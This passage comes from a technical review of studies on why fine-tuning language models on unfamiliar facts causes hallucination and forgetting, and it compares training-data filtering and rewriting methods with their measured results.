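| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other three types, which still had known training examples, never fell by more than about three points. Accuracy on real-world questions from Wikipedia data fell more in relative terms, but the size of the fall is unclear. Dang and colleagues report an average of about 9%, while their detailed results show accuracy dropping from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, a fall of 10% to 28%.

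Next, the researchers varied the share of unknown facts within one type from 5% to 100%. In one version they kept the remaining known facts of that type, and in the other they removed them. If each person supplies one question per type, replacing 5% of the birth years gives 50 unknown birth years alongside either 950 known ones or none. Unknown facts make up 1% to 2% of the whole training set in both cases, but the model did consistently worse when no known birth years remained. When known facts stayed in, accuracy fell slowly at first and steeply only once unknown facts dominated the type.

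Dang and colleagues conclude that a small question type consisting entirely of new facts is more disruptive than a mixed one. The result could also mean that known examples protect the type they belong to. Training with no birth-year questions would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the overall share of unfamiliar facts, which Gekhman and colleagues use in their formula, is a poor guide to the damage when those facts are concentrated in one type.

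In the previous section's example, filtering with a fairly accurate test left 20 unknown claims among 740. Under Gekhman and colleagues' formula, learning all 20 would lower accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. But if those 20 are the only birth years left in the data, accuracy on birth years could fall far more. After filtering, a trainer should therefore check that each kind of question still has some known examples.

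The finding also weakens the case for early stopping. Dang and colleagues found that accuracy on the replaced type had already fallen by 52% after one epoch, or roughly 125 weight updates. PaLM 2-S went through 240 to 480 updates before its best stopping point. How securely the model had learned the facts may explain part of the difference. Qwen had learned its invented biographies in a brief extra round of training, and even the comparison model answered only about half of the questions correctly. Less securely learned facts also suffered early in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. At the best stopping point, the model trained only on Unknown facts still did well on HighlyKnown questions but answered only 52.9% of MaybeKnown ones correctly, against 69.9% for the model trained on MaybeKnown facts.

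Results were similar with real facts. In questions about capitals, occupations, headquarters and the languages of written works, replacing the facts of one type with unknown ones cut accuracy on that type by 37% on average. Larger models did no better on the invented biographies, where accuracy fell by 81% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for Qwen2.5-32B after a single epoch.

Unfamiliar facts can also do damage in continued pre-training. When Dang and colleagues used the same kind of questions and answers at that stage, the model lost little with their original settings. With many more weight updates, however, accuracy on the unfamiliar type fell sharply, in one setting from 41.9% to 1.9% for birth years. Moving new facts to an earlier stage is therefore not enough to prevent this damage.

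### How the errors spread

Biography-Reasoning also includes 12 tasks in which the model has to recall a fact and then use it, such as naming the field a person's major belongs to, saying whether two people's majors are in the same field, or giving every second letter of a major's name. The researchers took each task in turn and switched its training examples to unknown people.

Training on unfamiliar facts in a reasoning task usually made the model much worse at that task. For example, accuracy at giving the tenth anniversary of someone's death fell from 67.7% to 9.1%. Accuracy on other reasoning tasks hardly changed. Accuracy on direct questions fell more on average, but the results were noisy, so they are weak evidence that unfamiliar facts in reasoning tasks damage unrelated knowledge. Across the 12 runs, accuracy on direct questions about majors ranged from 15.7% to 35.5%, compared with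 29.7% for the model trained only on known facts. On the Wikipedia questions, it ranged from 26.6% to 29.0%, compared with 28.6% for that model.

The wording of the questions turned out to matter more than their meaning. Dang and colleagues wrote four variants of each reasoning task and measured the fall in performance after training the original task on unknown facts:

| Test question compared with the training question | Fall in performance |
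|---|---|
| Identical form | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 5.9% |

A model trained to say whether unfamiliar people's birth years are odd is more likely to answer incorrectly when asked whether a birth year is even than when asked the original question in very different words. An evaluation that rephrases every question could therefore miss much of the damage.

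The researchers looked for an explanation in attention, the part of the network that controls how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They measured the model's attention to the person's name as it began to produce the fact. As the share of unknown facts rose, both attention to the name and accuracy fell. The model has nothing to recall about a name it has never seen, so it may come to rely on the rest of the question, which is the same for everybody.

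In a further experiment, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training. Accuracy recovered substantially on the unfamiliar type and on the Wikipedia questions. But on the Wikipedia questions, attention to the name fell further than without the penalty. Changes in the attention layers therefore seem to contribute to the errors, but reduced attention to the name cannot be the whole explanation.

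### Ending with known facts

If training on known facts strengthens a model's attention to names, adding a few known facts at the end might repair a model that has trained on unknown ones. Dang and colleagues call this method KnownPatch. They tested it on a deliberately bad case, in which the final 5%, 10% or 20% of the training examples were known and all the earlier ones were unknown. For comparison, they trained one model on the same examples in random order and another on the same amount of entirely known data.

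A 20% patch brought accuracy on the invented people close to that of the model trained only on known facts, and raised accuracy on the Wikipedia questions slightly above that model's. Even a 5% patch did much better than the shuffled data. Since the shuffled model was trained on the same examples, the benefit came from their order. The patch also helped with types of fact that it left out, so it must do more than reteach particular answers. Many of the lost answers were evidently still in the weights, but the model had stopped retrieving them.

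Mixing known facts into the training data is less dependable. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 new facts through a small LoRA adapter. With ten new facts, adding ten known ones for each reduced the rate at which questions fell into a worse knowledge category from 0.245 to 0.158. With 50 new facts, the same ratio raised that rate slightly, from 0.148 to 0.160. With 3,000 new facts, the model learned only 48% of them at that ratio, compared with 98% without the known facts.

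Those experiments also provide a little evidence that training on new facts makes a model more likely to invent answers. After this training, the model became more confident and rarely declined to answer. Its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong, fell as the number of new facts grew.

KnownPatch is attractive because it requires less labelling. Finding every unfamiliar fact in a large training set is laborious and error-prone, but finding a few hundred examples that the model clearly knows is easy. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest including some MaybeKnown facts among them. A trainer who also wants the model to keep the new facts should test those separately, because recovering old answers does not show that the model has kept the new ones.

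## Why unfamiliar facts lead to wrong answers

KnownPatch's success suggests that fine-tuning can make a model stop using facts it still has stored. Other experiments suggest that new facts overwrite old ones, and still others suggest that models learn to guess. The choice of remedy depends on the cause. For example, rewriting the unfamiliar answers should stop a model from learning to guess, but a trainer who wants the model to learn new facts needs some way to protect the old ones.

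### One guess for every unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the conjecture about guessing into a prediction they could test. Suppose that nothing in a model's weights links an unfamiliar question to its answer. The model can still lower its loss by learning which answers unfamiliar examples tend to have. The best it can do without using the question at all is

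$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples and $s_i$ is the training answer to question $x_i$. In words, this "blind guess" is the one set of answer probabilities that gives the lowest total loss when the model uses it for every unfamiliar question alike. In SFT it equals the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. If 30% of them have the answer "Texas", the blind guess gives Texas a probability of 30%. Kang and colleagues proposed that fine-tuned models learn this guess and fall back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar.

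One test of this idea used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. A question counted as more unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a lower probability. In one training set, the correct letters were spread evenly over all four options. In another, they were spread evenly only for the familiar questions, while the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. Guessing evenly between B and C on those unfamiliar questions gives a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), compared with ln 4 (about 1.39) for guessing evenly among all four letters, so the model can lower its loss by learning the pattern.

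On familiar test questions, both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread letters moved towards equal probabilities for all four. The other model moved towards splitting its probability equally between B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D. That preference comes from the labels on the unfamiliar training examples, not from lost knowledge.

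A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Here the researchers sampled 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar a question was. They then fine-tuned three models on the same questions with different labels:

| Labels in the training data | Replies as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer for every question | More and more wrong answers |
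| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| Equally many "I don't know" labels, placed at random | No change with familiarity |

The control with random labels shows that a model must see "I don't know" paired with unfamiliar questions to learn when to abstain, and that seeing the label often is not enough. The experiment also implies that the model has some internal signal of how familiar a question is, since it could not otherwise have applied the label to the right test questions. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning and in models trained to predict rewards.

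Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is about questions that the model cannot answer, so it does not explain why fine-tuning would make a model forget who founded Science of Mind. They also leave open what happens with partly familiar questions. Not every invented answer is a blind guess, which would match the overall frequencies of birthplaces, employers and so on. The overconfident predictions that Zucchet and colleagues found in their small models did not match those frequencies.

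### Ignoring the name in the question

A model can recall many facts only some of the time. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that fine-tuning on little-known facts can stop a model from using these partly learned facts, even if pre-training covered all the facts, including the little-known ones.

In one simulation, pre-training included some subjects far more often than others, and fine-tuning then taught the model to answer questions about a sample of those subjects. Fine-tuning on the most frequent subjects gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least frequent. This gap appeared even when the model could complete every fact in the form used in pre-training, and it shrank when pre-training lasted longer. A fact can therefore be a harmful training example even if the model has stored it, when it is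 stored only weakly.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a simplified, one-layer model. It scores each possible answer by adding points from the name and from the rest of the question, each weighted by attention. For example, the correct answer to "What is Ada Brandt's occupation?" might be "geologist". The name contributes 6 points to "geologist", while the word "occupation" contributes 3 points to "actor", a common answer to such questions. With equal attention weights of 0.5, "geologist" wins by 3 to 1.5. If the weight on the name falls to 0.3 and the weight on "occupation" rises to 0.7, "actor" wins by 2.1 to 1.8. The model answers incorrectly, although its stored information about Ada Brandt has not changed. If her name had contributed 12 points, "geologist" would still win by 3.6 to 2.1.

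The name's contribution to the correct answer is what Ghosal and colleagues call the salience of a fact:

$$S(s, r, a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\, \phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $r$ is the type of fact, and $a$ is the answer. The function $\phi$ gives the vector for a token, and the matrix $W_V$ stores the associations. Under certain conditions, salience is provably at least proportional to the number of times the fact appeared in pre-training. The higher the salience, the further attention to the subject's name can fall before the answer changes.

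Fine-tuning shifts attention towards whichever part of the question better predicts the training answer. This is the name when the person is famous, but it may be the word "occupation" when the person is obscure, because "actor" is at least a plausible guess. Every question of this type contains the word "occupation", so giving it more attention reduces the influence of every name. Ghosal and colleagues call this attention imbalance. Training on examples about well-known people shifts attention back towards the name.

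They tested the prediction on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. They kept only the questions about countries, sports and occupations that had the most frequent answer of each kind: USA, soccer and actor. They then split these into two halves by the popularity of the subject. Questions about Chrysler and a company called Robinson both had the answer "USA", but Chrysler was in the more popular half and Robinson in the less popular one. The test questions all had answers other than these three, so a model that had only learned to reply "actor" would get them wrong.

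The model trained on popular subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.4% for the one trained on obscure subjects. Without fine-tuning or worked examples, the figure was 20.1%. The two trained models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, but the one trained on popular subjects did better on less popular ones. This fits the theory, under which accuracy should drop first on weakly stored facts. It also rules out the explanation that a model does best on questions resembling its training data. Measurements inside Llama showed more attention to the subject's name after training on popular subjects.

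The effect also appeared in less artificial training sets. Fine-tuning on the better-known half of the data beat fine-tuning on the other half by 7% on MMLU, 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions, which Gekhman and colleagues also used. On MMLU's history questions, Llama 2 7B reached 61.4% accuracy when fine-tuned on the better-known half, 58.8% with the whole set and 55.6% with the lesser-known half. These gaps remained although the researchers tuned early stopping separately for each dataset. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, a randomly chosen half did only slightly worse than the better-known half, which suggests that including some well-known examples provides most of the benefit.

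However, Gekhman and colleagues got higher accuracy from fine-tuning on facts that their model sometimes recalled than on facts it always recalled. The formulas in Ghosal and colleagues' analysis suggest a possible reason. In these formulas, how much an example strengthens the model's use of the name depends on the difference between the correct answer and the model's current prediction. If the model already gives the correct answer with near certainty, that difference is almost zero and the example has little effect. A fact that the model has stored but does not reliably produce could therefore strengthen the use of names the most, though Ghosal and colleagues did not test this.

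Evidence on whether attention is the main cause is mixed. Dang and colleagues found that attention to names fell along with accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues largely rejected this explanation. When they trained their models on new people, accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, but the attention patterns remained stable. They also reproduced the main pattern in a small network with no attention layers. They concluded that the damage occurs mainly in the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table, when new entries corrupt old ones.

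A difference in study design may explain part of the disagreement. Zucchet and colleagues used the same kind of biography in both stages of training, so fine-tuning taught no new format. In the other two studies, the models learned to answer questions while training on unfamiliar facts, which probably made fine-tuning more likely to change how much weight they gave the name relative to the rest of the question.

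### Overwriting facts about similar names

Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate three explanations. One is that the model learns a general habit of answering without grounds from unfamiliar examples. The capacity explanation is that new facts take up limited storage space and push old ones out. Their own proposal is interference, in which a new fact damages mainly those stored facts whose subjects the model represents in a similar way. Only if interference is the cause should the harm depend much on what the new names look like.

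Every new fact in the experiment placed an invented location in a real country. Some of the names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B between 1,000 and a million of these facts and measured how far its accuracy fell on known facts that they had left out of training. The model learned all the new facts in every case.

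Accuracy on the known facts fell by 39 percentage points with a million recombined names, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at any scale. Lack of space cannot explain the difference, because a million identifiers bring as many new facts to store as a million names. A rough calculation also makes a shortage unlikely. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so the answers to a million such questions come to less than a megabyte, in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The experiment does not show what would happen in a model much closer to its storage limit.

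To find out whether the degree of similarity matters, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each recombined name with pieces of identifiers. They then measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, forgetting rose with similarity:

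| New names | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The form of the answers made almost no difference. With a million new facts, recombined names lowered the score by 38 to 41 points and identifiers lowered it by about 4, whether the countries had real names, invented names or random labels.

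A newly learned answer can spread to questions where it does not belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted odd texts into a model's training one at a time. After a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. They call this priming. Across 1,320 texts and three families of models, priming was strongest when the key word had been improbable in its context before training, and very weak when its probability had been above about one in a thousand. Priming was also much weaker on questions about other themes.

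The two findings are compatible. Sun and colleagues trained on the same text in 20 to 40 consecutive updates, which favours a single answer. Kaplan and colleagues spread their new facts almost evenly over many countries, so no country became much more probable relative to the others. They also counted only known answers that the model lost, while Sun and colleagues measured how many times more probable the new word became. A word can become a hundred times more probable, say from 0.01% to 1%, and still rarely replace the right answer. But if nearly all the unfamiliar questions in the training data have the same answer, the model will probably give that answer to other questions too.

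### Milan and Bergadena

To explain why similar names matter, Kaplan and colleagues describe the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each place $x$ has a key, the vector $k_x$ that represents its name, and each country $y$ has an answer vector $u_y$. The memory is a single matrix that adds up all the stored pairs, and multiplying it by a key gives a score for each country:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

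where $f(x)$ is the country stored for place $x$. The model answers with the country that has the highest score. Because all the facts share one matrix, changing it for one key also changes the result for every key that points in a similar direction.

Now suppose the model trains on a new fact, that place $x_j$ is in country $a_j$. One step of training changes the score of country $y$ for a stored place $x_h$ by

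$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions for $x_j$. The part before the dot is the size of the push towards country $y$. The last term is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of that push reaches the stored place.

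Suppose that for Milan, the model gives Italy a score of 5 and Greece a score of 2. Each step that trains the model to place Bergadena in Greece adds 0.1 to Greece's score for Bergadena. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, the same step adds 0.07 to Greece's score for Milan. After 43 such steps, on Bergadena or similar places in Greece, Greece's score for Milan has risen by 3.01 to 5.01. If Italy's score has not changed, the model now puts Milan in Greece. If the new place is Loc_fcfb46ee and the overlap is only 0.05, each step adds 0.005 to Greece's score for Milan, and the same error takes more than 600 steps.

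In the experiment, the new places were in many different countries, so the pushes partly cancelled out. What remains behaves like a random fluctuation, whose size depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, $S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h} \rangle^2$. In Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, the chance of forgetting a stored fact falls as the ratio

$$R_h = \frac{m_h\sqrt{d}}{\eta\sqrt{S_h}}$$

rises. Here $m_h$ is the margin by which the right answer led before fine-tuning (3 points for Milan), and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vectors. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, with greater overlap and with a higher learning rate, and less likely if the model was confident to begin with.

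The last prediction fits results on real facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 21 points (from 64% to 43%) on MaybeKnown questions outside the training set, and by about 13 points on HighlyKnown questions. But attention imbalance would also affect weakly stored facts the most, so this result does not favour one explanation over the other.

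The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but its predictions are wrong if the overlaps equal the similarities in the table. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, $S_h$ would average at least a million times 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 recombined names it could not exceed 10,000, since no overlap is greater than 1. The identifiers should then cause more forgetting, but they cause a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the recombined names. Identifiers must therefore overlap with real places far less in whatever part of the network stores these facts than the similarities in the table would imply.

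Kaplan and colleagues present the model as qualitative and acknowledge other simplifications. The derivation assumes that no two new facts share a country, for example, although in their data many do. It also treats the keys as fixed, while their measurements show that the keys move. The representations of known places shifted by about 5% during the first epoch with both kinds of name. With identifiers the shift stopped there, but with recombined names it reached about 11%. (Self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output, also kept it near 5%.)

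### Which explanation fits which error

Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning. Their results are therefore strong evidence about forgetting but provide little evidence about answers a model invents because it never knew the real ones. They argue that learned guessing should cause the same harm whatever the new names look like. This is a fair objection to the idea that models learn a general habit of answering without grounds. But in Kang and colleagues' version, a model guesses blindly only when a question is unfamiliar. Milan is familiar, so their hypothesis does not imply that the model would get it wrong.

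Identifiers are also easy to tell apart from real place names, so a model could apply what it learns from them, including a habit of guessing, only to strings that look like identifiers. The intermediate names do not show whether this happens, because names less similar to real ones are also easier to recognise as different. A more direct test would be to ask the fine-tuned models about obscure real places and count how often they name a country when they could have abstained.

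Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy also fell on question types that were not in the training data, and they took this as support for learned guessing. However, they measured only accuracy, and a habit of blindly guessing locations would not supply an answer to a question about who founded a company. The simplest version of attention imbalance doesn't explain the result either, because it ties the harmful change to the words of one question type. Interference could explain it if the names of companies and places overlap somewhat, and less overlap would also fit the smaller loss on the new question types.

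The timing of the damage is another clue to whether the cause is suppressed recall or interference. Guessing blindly lowers the training loss most before the model has memorised the new answers, and brings no further benefit afterwards. A model that has memorised the country of each of a million invented places, for example, must be using their names. Damage from suppressed recall should therefore come mostly early in training. In the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues and of Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on known facts fell mainly while the model was memorising new ones, which points to interference. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, most of the damage came in the first epoch, probably before the model had memorised much, so suppressed recall is more plausible there. Zucchet and colleagues' models fit neither pattern neatly, because they lost old facts early but showed no clear change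 in attention.

The table shows how well each explanation accounts for the main observations:

| Observation | Learned guessing | Suppressed recall | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to unfamiliar questions copy the labels of unfamiliar training examples | Yes | In part | No |
| Little-known facts do harm even if pre-training included them | In part | Yes | In part |
| Names like real ones do much more harm than identifiers | No | No | Yes |
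| Damage follows the wording of the question | In part | Yes | No |
| Known facts at the end of training restore lost answers | In part | Yes | Only if the old facts survive |
| Known facts disappear while attention stays stable | No | No | Yes |

Interference is marked "no" for wording because Kaplan and colleagues included only the overlap between subjects in their equations. They also used a single question template throughout, so their experiments could not show an effect of wording. In Dang and colleagues' tests, the damage varied with the wording even though every version of a question used the same kind of names.

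More than one of these explanations is probably correct. Learned guessing best explains why a model invents answers to questions it could never answer. Suppressed recall and interference both explain why a model loses answers it once had, and they may be hard to separate in practice. Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggest that interference might damage the route to a fact without erasing the fact. The associative memory could also explain some invented answers. An unfamiliar name still has a key, and if that key resembles Bergamo's, the memory will tend to return Italy. This might be why Zucchet and colleagues' models were so confident about people they had not been trained on, but neither study tested it.

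Removing unfamiliar facts from the training answers should help whichever explanation is right, since all three kinds of damage start with training on facts that the model knows poorly or not at all. But removing too many facts can also lower accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from about 16% to between 4% and 5%. When the training data included unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 14%. They suggest that practice on easy facts makes harder facts less accessible.

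## Filtering and rewriting the training answers

A trainer who knows which facts are unfamiliar to the base model can delete the training answers that contain them, or remove only the unfamiliar claims. The trainer can also have the base model write the answers, in the hope that it will use only facts it has stored. An invented biography shows how the results differ. The prompt is "Tell me about Marta Kolbe", and the human-written training answer is "Marta Kolbe was a German botanist. She was born in Leipzig in 1902, studied in Jena and wrote a field guide to alpine mosses."

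Suppose the base model reliably recalls that Kolbe was a German botanist and wrote the guide to mosses, but not where or when she was born or where she studied. Standard SFT trains the model to state all five claims.

### Dropping whole examples

Deleting unfamiliar examples worked well for Gekhman and colleagues, whose training answers each contained a single fact, but it is wasteful with longer answers. Deleting the Kolbe biography because of one unfamiliar birth year would also remove the two facts the model knows. In the Open Assistant data, Becker and colleagues found that only 1,134 of 3,467 answers had no unknown claims. Dropping the rest would remove two thirds of the examples to eliminate the roughly 13% of claims that are unknown.

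A milder approach is to rank the examples by familiarity and keep those at the top. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called NOVA. The base model answers each prompt several times, and NOVA measures how closely these answers agree with each other and what share of them mean the same as the training answer. In early experiments, selecting examples on familiarity alone reduced hallucination but made the model worse at following instructions, so the final ranking gives equal weight to familiarity and a separate score for the example's quality.

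Si and colleagues used NOVA to rank the 52,002 machine-written examples in Alpaca, then trained a model on the top 5%. On a biography test, 50.3% of the model's claims were true, compared with 42.4% after training on the full set. But three other selection methods, which don't take the base model's knowledge into account, reached 47.9% to 48.2% with the same amount of data. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using a small, well-chosen set, and only about two points from choosing examples familiar to the base model. The advantage over the full set also shrank as NOVA kept more data, to 3.5 points at 15%.

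### Training on the base model's own answers

The idea of using the base model's own answers comes from a surprising result in *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024). Llama 2 7B wrote biographies from memory and then with retrieved documents, which raised the share of true claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. Yet fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies produced a slightly less accurate model. When it wrote about new people from memory, 35.7% of its claims were true, compared with 37.9% for a model fine-tuned on the biographies written from memory.

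The difference was much larger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair to the other. The share of true claims fell to 23.5% when the preferred biography was always the one written with documents, but rose to 41.6% when both biographies came from memory and an automatic fact-checker picked the better one.

FLAME's version of SFT applies this finding to a general training set:

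1. A language model sorts the prompts into those that need facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.
2. Prompts that need no facts keep their human-written answers.
3. For each of the others, the trainer finds five similar prompts and shows them to the base model together with their human-written answers. The base model then writes ten answers to the original prompt, which replace the human one.

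For Kolbe, the base model might write, "Marta Kolbe was a German botanist. She was born in Dresden in 1911, taught in Vienna and wrote a field guide to alpine mosses." Suppose she did teach in Vienna, which the human writer left out, but the birthplace and birth year are wrong guesses. FLAME does no fact-checking at this stage, so the wrong guesses stay in the training answer.

Evidence Rewrite, one of two methods that Becker and colleagues introduced, adds the missing check. The base model writes an answer and then a version twice as long, because the check will remove some of the text. A second model, gpt-4o-mini, splits the longer version into claims and compares each with five Wikipedia passages. It then writes a new answer from the claims the passages support, or a refusal if too little is left. The Kolbe answer becomes "Marta Kolbe was a German botanist who taught in Vienna and wrote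 a field guide to alpine mosses."

### Cutting claims from the human answers

Human-written answers are usually true, so a trainer who starts from them only has to look for claims unfamiliar to the model. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper that introduced UNIT, describes a way to do this called UNITcut. It uses claim-conditioned probability to identify the least certain quarter of the claims, and another language model then writes a fluent answer from the rest. If an answer has no claims left, an apology containing no information replaces it.

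UNITcut would probably remove Leipzig and 1902 from the Kolbe biography. It might keep Jena, because the words "German botanist" earlier in the answer make a German university town easier to predict. The new answer would be "Marta Kolbe was a German botanist who studied in Jena and wrote a field guide to alpine mosses", which still contains one unfamiliar claim.

The score is also unsuitable for calculations because it depends on earlier words. If a worked solution wrongly states that a = 3, the model will be confident that a + 1 = 4, even though that is also wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore apply UNITcut only to prompts that ask for information.

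UNITcut was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, with eight training mixtures each. Each mixture contained between 10% and 100% of LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers on subjects such as finance and biomedicine, with or without a general-purpose set called LIMA. UNITcut raised the share of true claims in every case, on biographies and on WildHalu, a test about real people, places and things that often lack a Wikipedia page. The gains were larger for Llama, the weaker model. With all of LFRQA and no LIMA, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5% for Llama and from 49.6% to 54.4% for Qwen.

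For Llama, the harm grew with the amount of unfamiliar material. As the LFRQA portion rose from 10% to 100%, Llama's accuracy on biographies after standard SFT fell from 56.5% to 50.2%, and the gain from UNITcut rose from 3 points to 20. Qwen showed no such decline.

UNITcut can make answers less informative. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on LIMA alone and judge which were more informative, regardless of whether they were true. Llama's score fell by 6 to 18 points in all 16 comparisons, but Qwen's rose in 11 of 16.

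Recall Rewrite, the other method from Becker and colleagues, also starts from the human answer. It tests whether the base model can recall each claim when asked separate questions. Then gpt-5-mini removes everything that states or implies a claim the model could not recall, leaving the structure and style unchanged. The Kolbe answer becomes "Marta Kolbe was a German botanist who wrote a field guide to alpine mosses."

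Most edits are light. Half of the rewritten answers, not counting refusals, keep at least 97% of their original characters. One answer uses the fact that woodchucks eat up to a pound of vegetation a day to estimate how much wood one could chuck. The base model did not know the figure, so gpt-5-mini replaced it with "a modest amount", both there and in the answer's conclusion.

Some edits go wrong. In an answer about ChatGPT, gpt-5-mini dropped a sentence about the program's abilities even though every claim in it had passed the test. In another case, it removed the name of a song and left a question about "the song". It also restructured some code because the base model had failed on a claim about how one construction works.

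More serious mistakes occurred when gpt-5-mini had to decide whether enough of an answer was left. It turned 302 of the 3,467 answers into refusals. Some refusals were reasonable, such as the one for a prompt quoting lyrics from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", which the base model attributed to U2 all ten times. But in 114 cases at least three quarters of the claims that needed stored knowledge had passed, and in seven cases no claim had failed. One of those seven was a logic puzzle about pizza that required no factual knowledge. Code appeared in 31% of the refused answers and 14% of the others. Becker and colleagues suggest never refusing when no claim has been removed, which would prevent some of these errors.

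### The methods compared on one model

Becker and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen 3 4B on each kind of answer to the Open Assistant prompts, keeping the training settings the same. They asked each model about 500 WildHalu subjects and 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and checked its claims automatically against Google Search results or Wikipedia. The table gives the number of supported claims and their share of all claims that the evidence either supported or contradicted.

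| Training answers | WildHalu, supported claims | WildHalu, share | Biography, supported claims | Biography, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 8,059 | 76.6% | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 7,882 | 73.0% | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 80.1% | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNITcut | 8,111 | 81.2% | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 84.2% | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but UNITcut may offer the better trade-off. Going by the figures, standard SFT produced about 9,000 false claims in the biographies. UNITcut reduced that to about 6,100 with almost no loss of true claims, while Recall Rewrite reduced it to about 2,000 but lost half of the true ones.

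Much of that loss came from refusals, since the Recall Rewrite model declined to write about half of the people. Most of these were people about whom the standard model made things up, so leaving them out raises the share of true claims even if the remaining biographies are no better. On the 248 people both models described, the share rose from about 49% to 56%. Recall Rewrite therefore improves the answers it gives, but by less than the 20 points in the table.

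Rewriting the answers had little effect on general ability. Averaged over tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions, standard SFT scored 69.8. FLAME scored 69.4, Recall Rewrite 68.9, UNITcut 68.5 and Evidence Rewrite 68.2.

Recall Rewrite lost the most in instruction following (from 57.5 to 54.3) and mathematics (from 83.6 to 81.3). Refusals explain the drop in instruction following. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems, and its training data had included a refusal to tell a funny joke. On the other prompts, it did as well as the standard model.

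The mathematics result is less clear. Becker and colleagues attribute the loss to chance variation between training runs, because the errors were ordinary slips and the model never refused to answer. But every set of altered answers gave a lower mathematics score than the originals, so altering the answers may cause a small but real loss.

### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods in the table differ in several ways, including answer length and the number of refusals. In a more controlled experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts, the 302 refusals and the number of answers (1,777) fixed and varied which claims the answers contained. Of the claims that needed stored knowledge, all, half or none were known to the base model. Claims that needed no stored knowledge stayed in every version.

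| Known claims in training | WildHalu, supported claims | WildHalu, share | Biography, supported claims | Biography, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,418 | 84.7% | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 5,806 | 78.7% | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4,458 | 79.0% | 3,680 | 39.1% |

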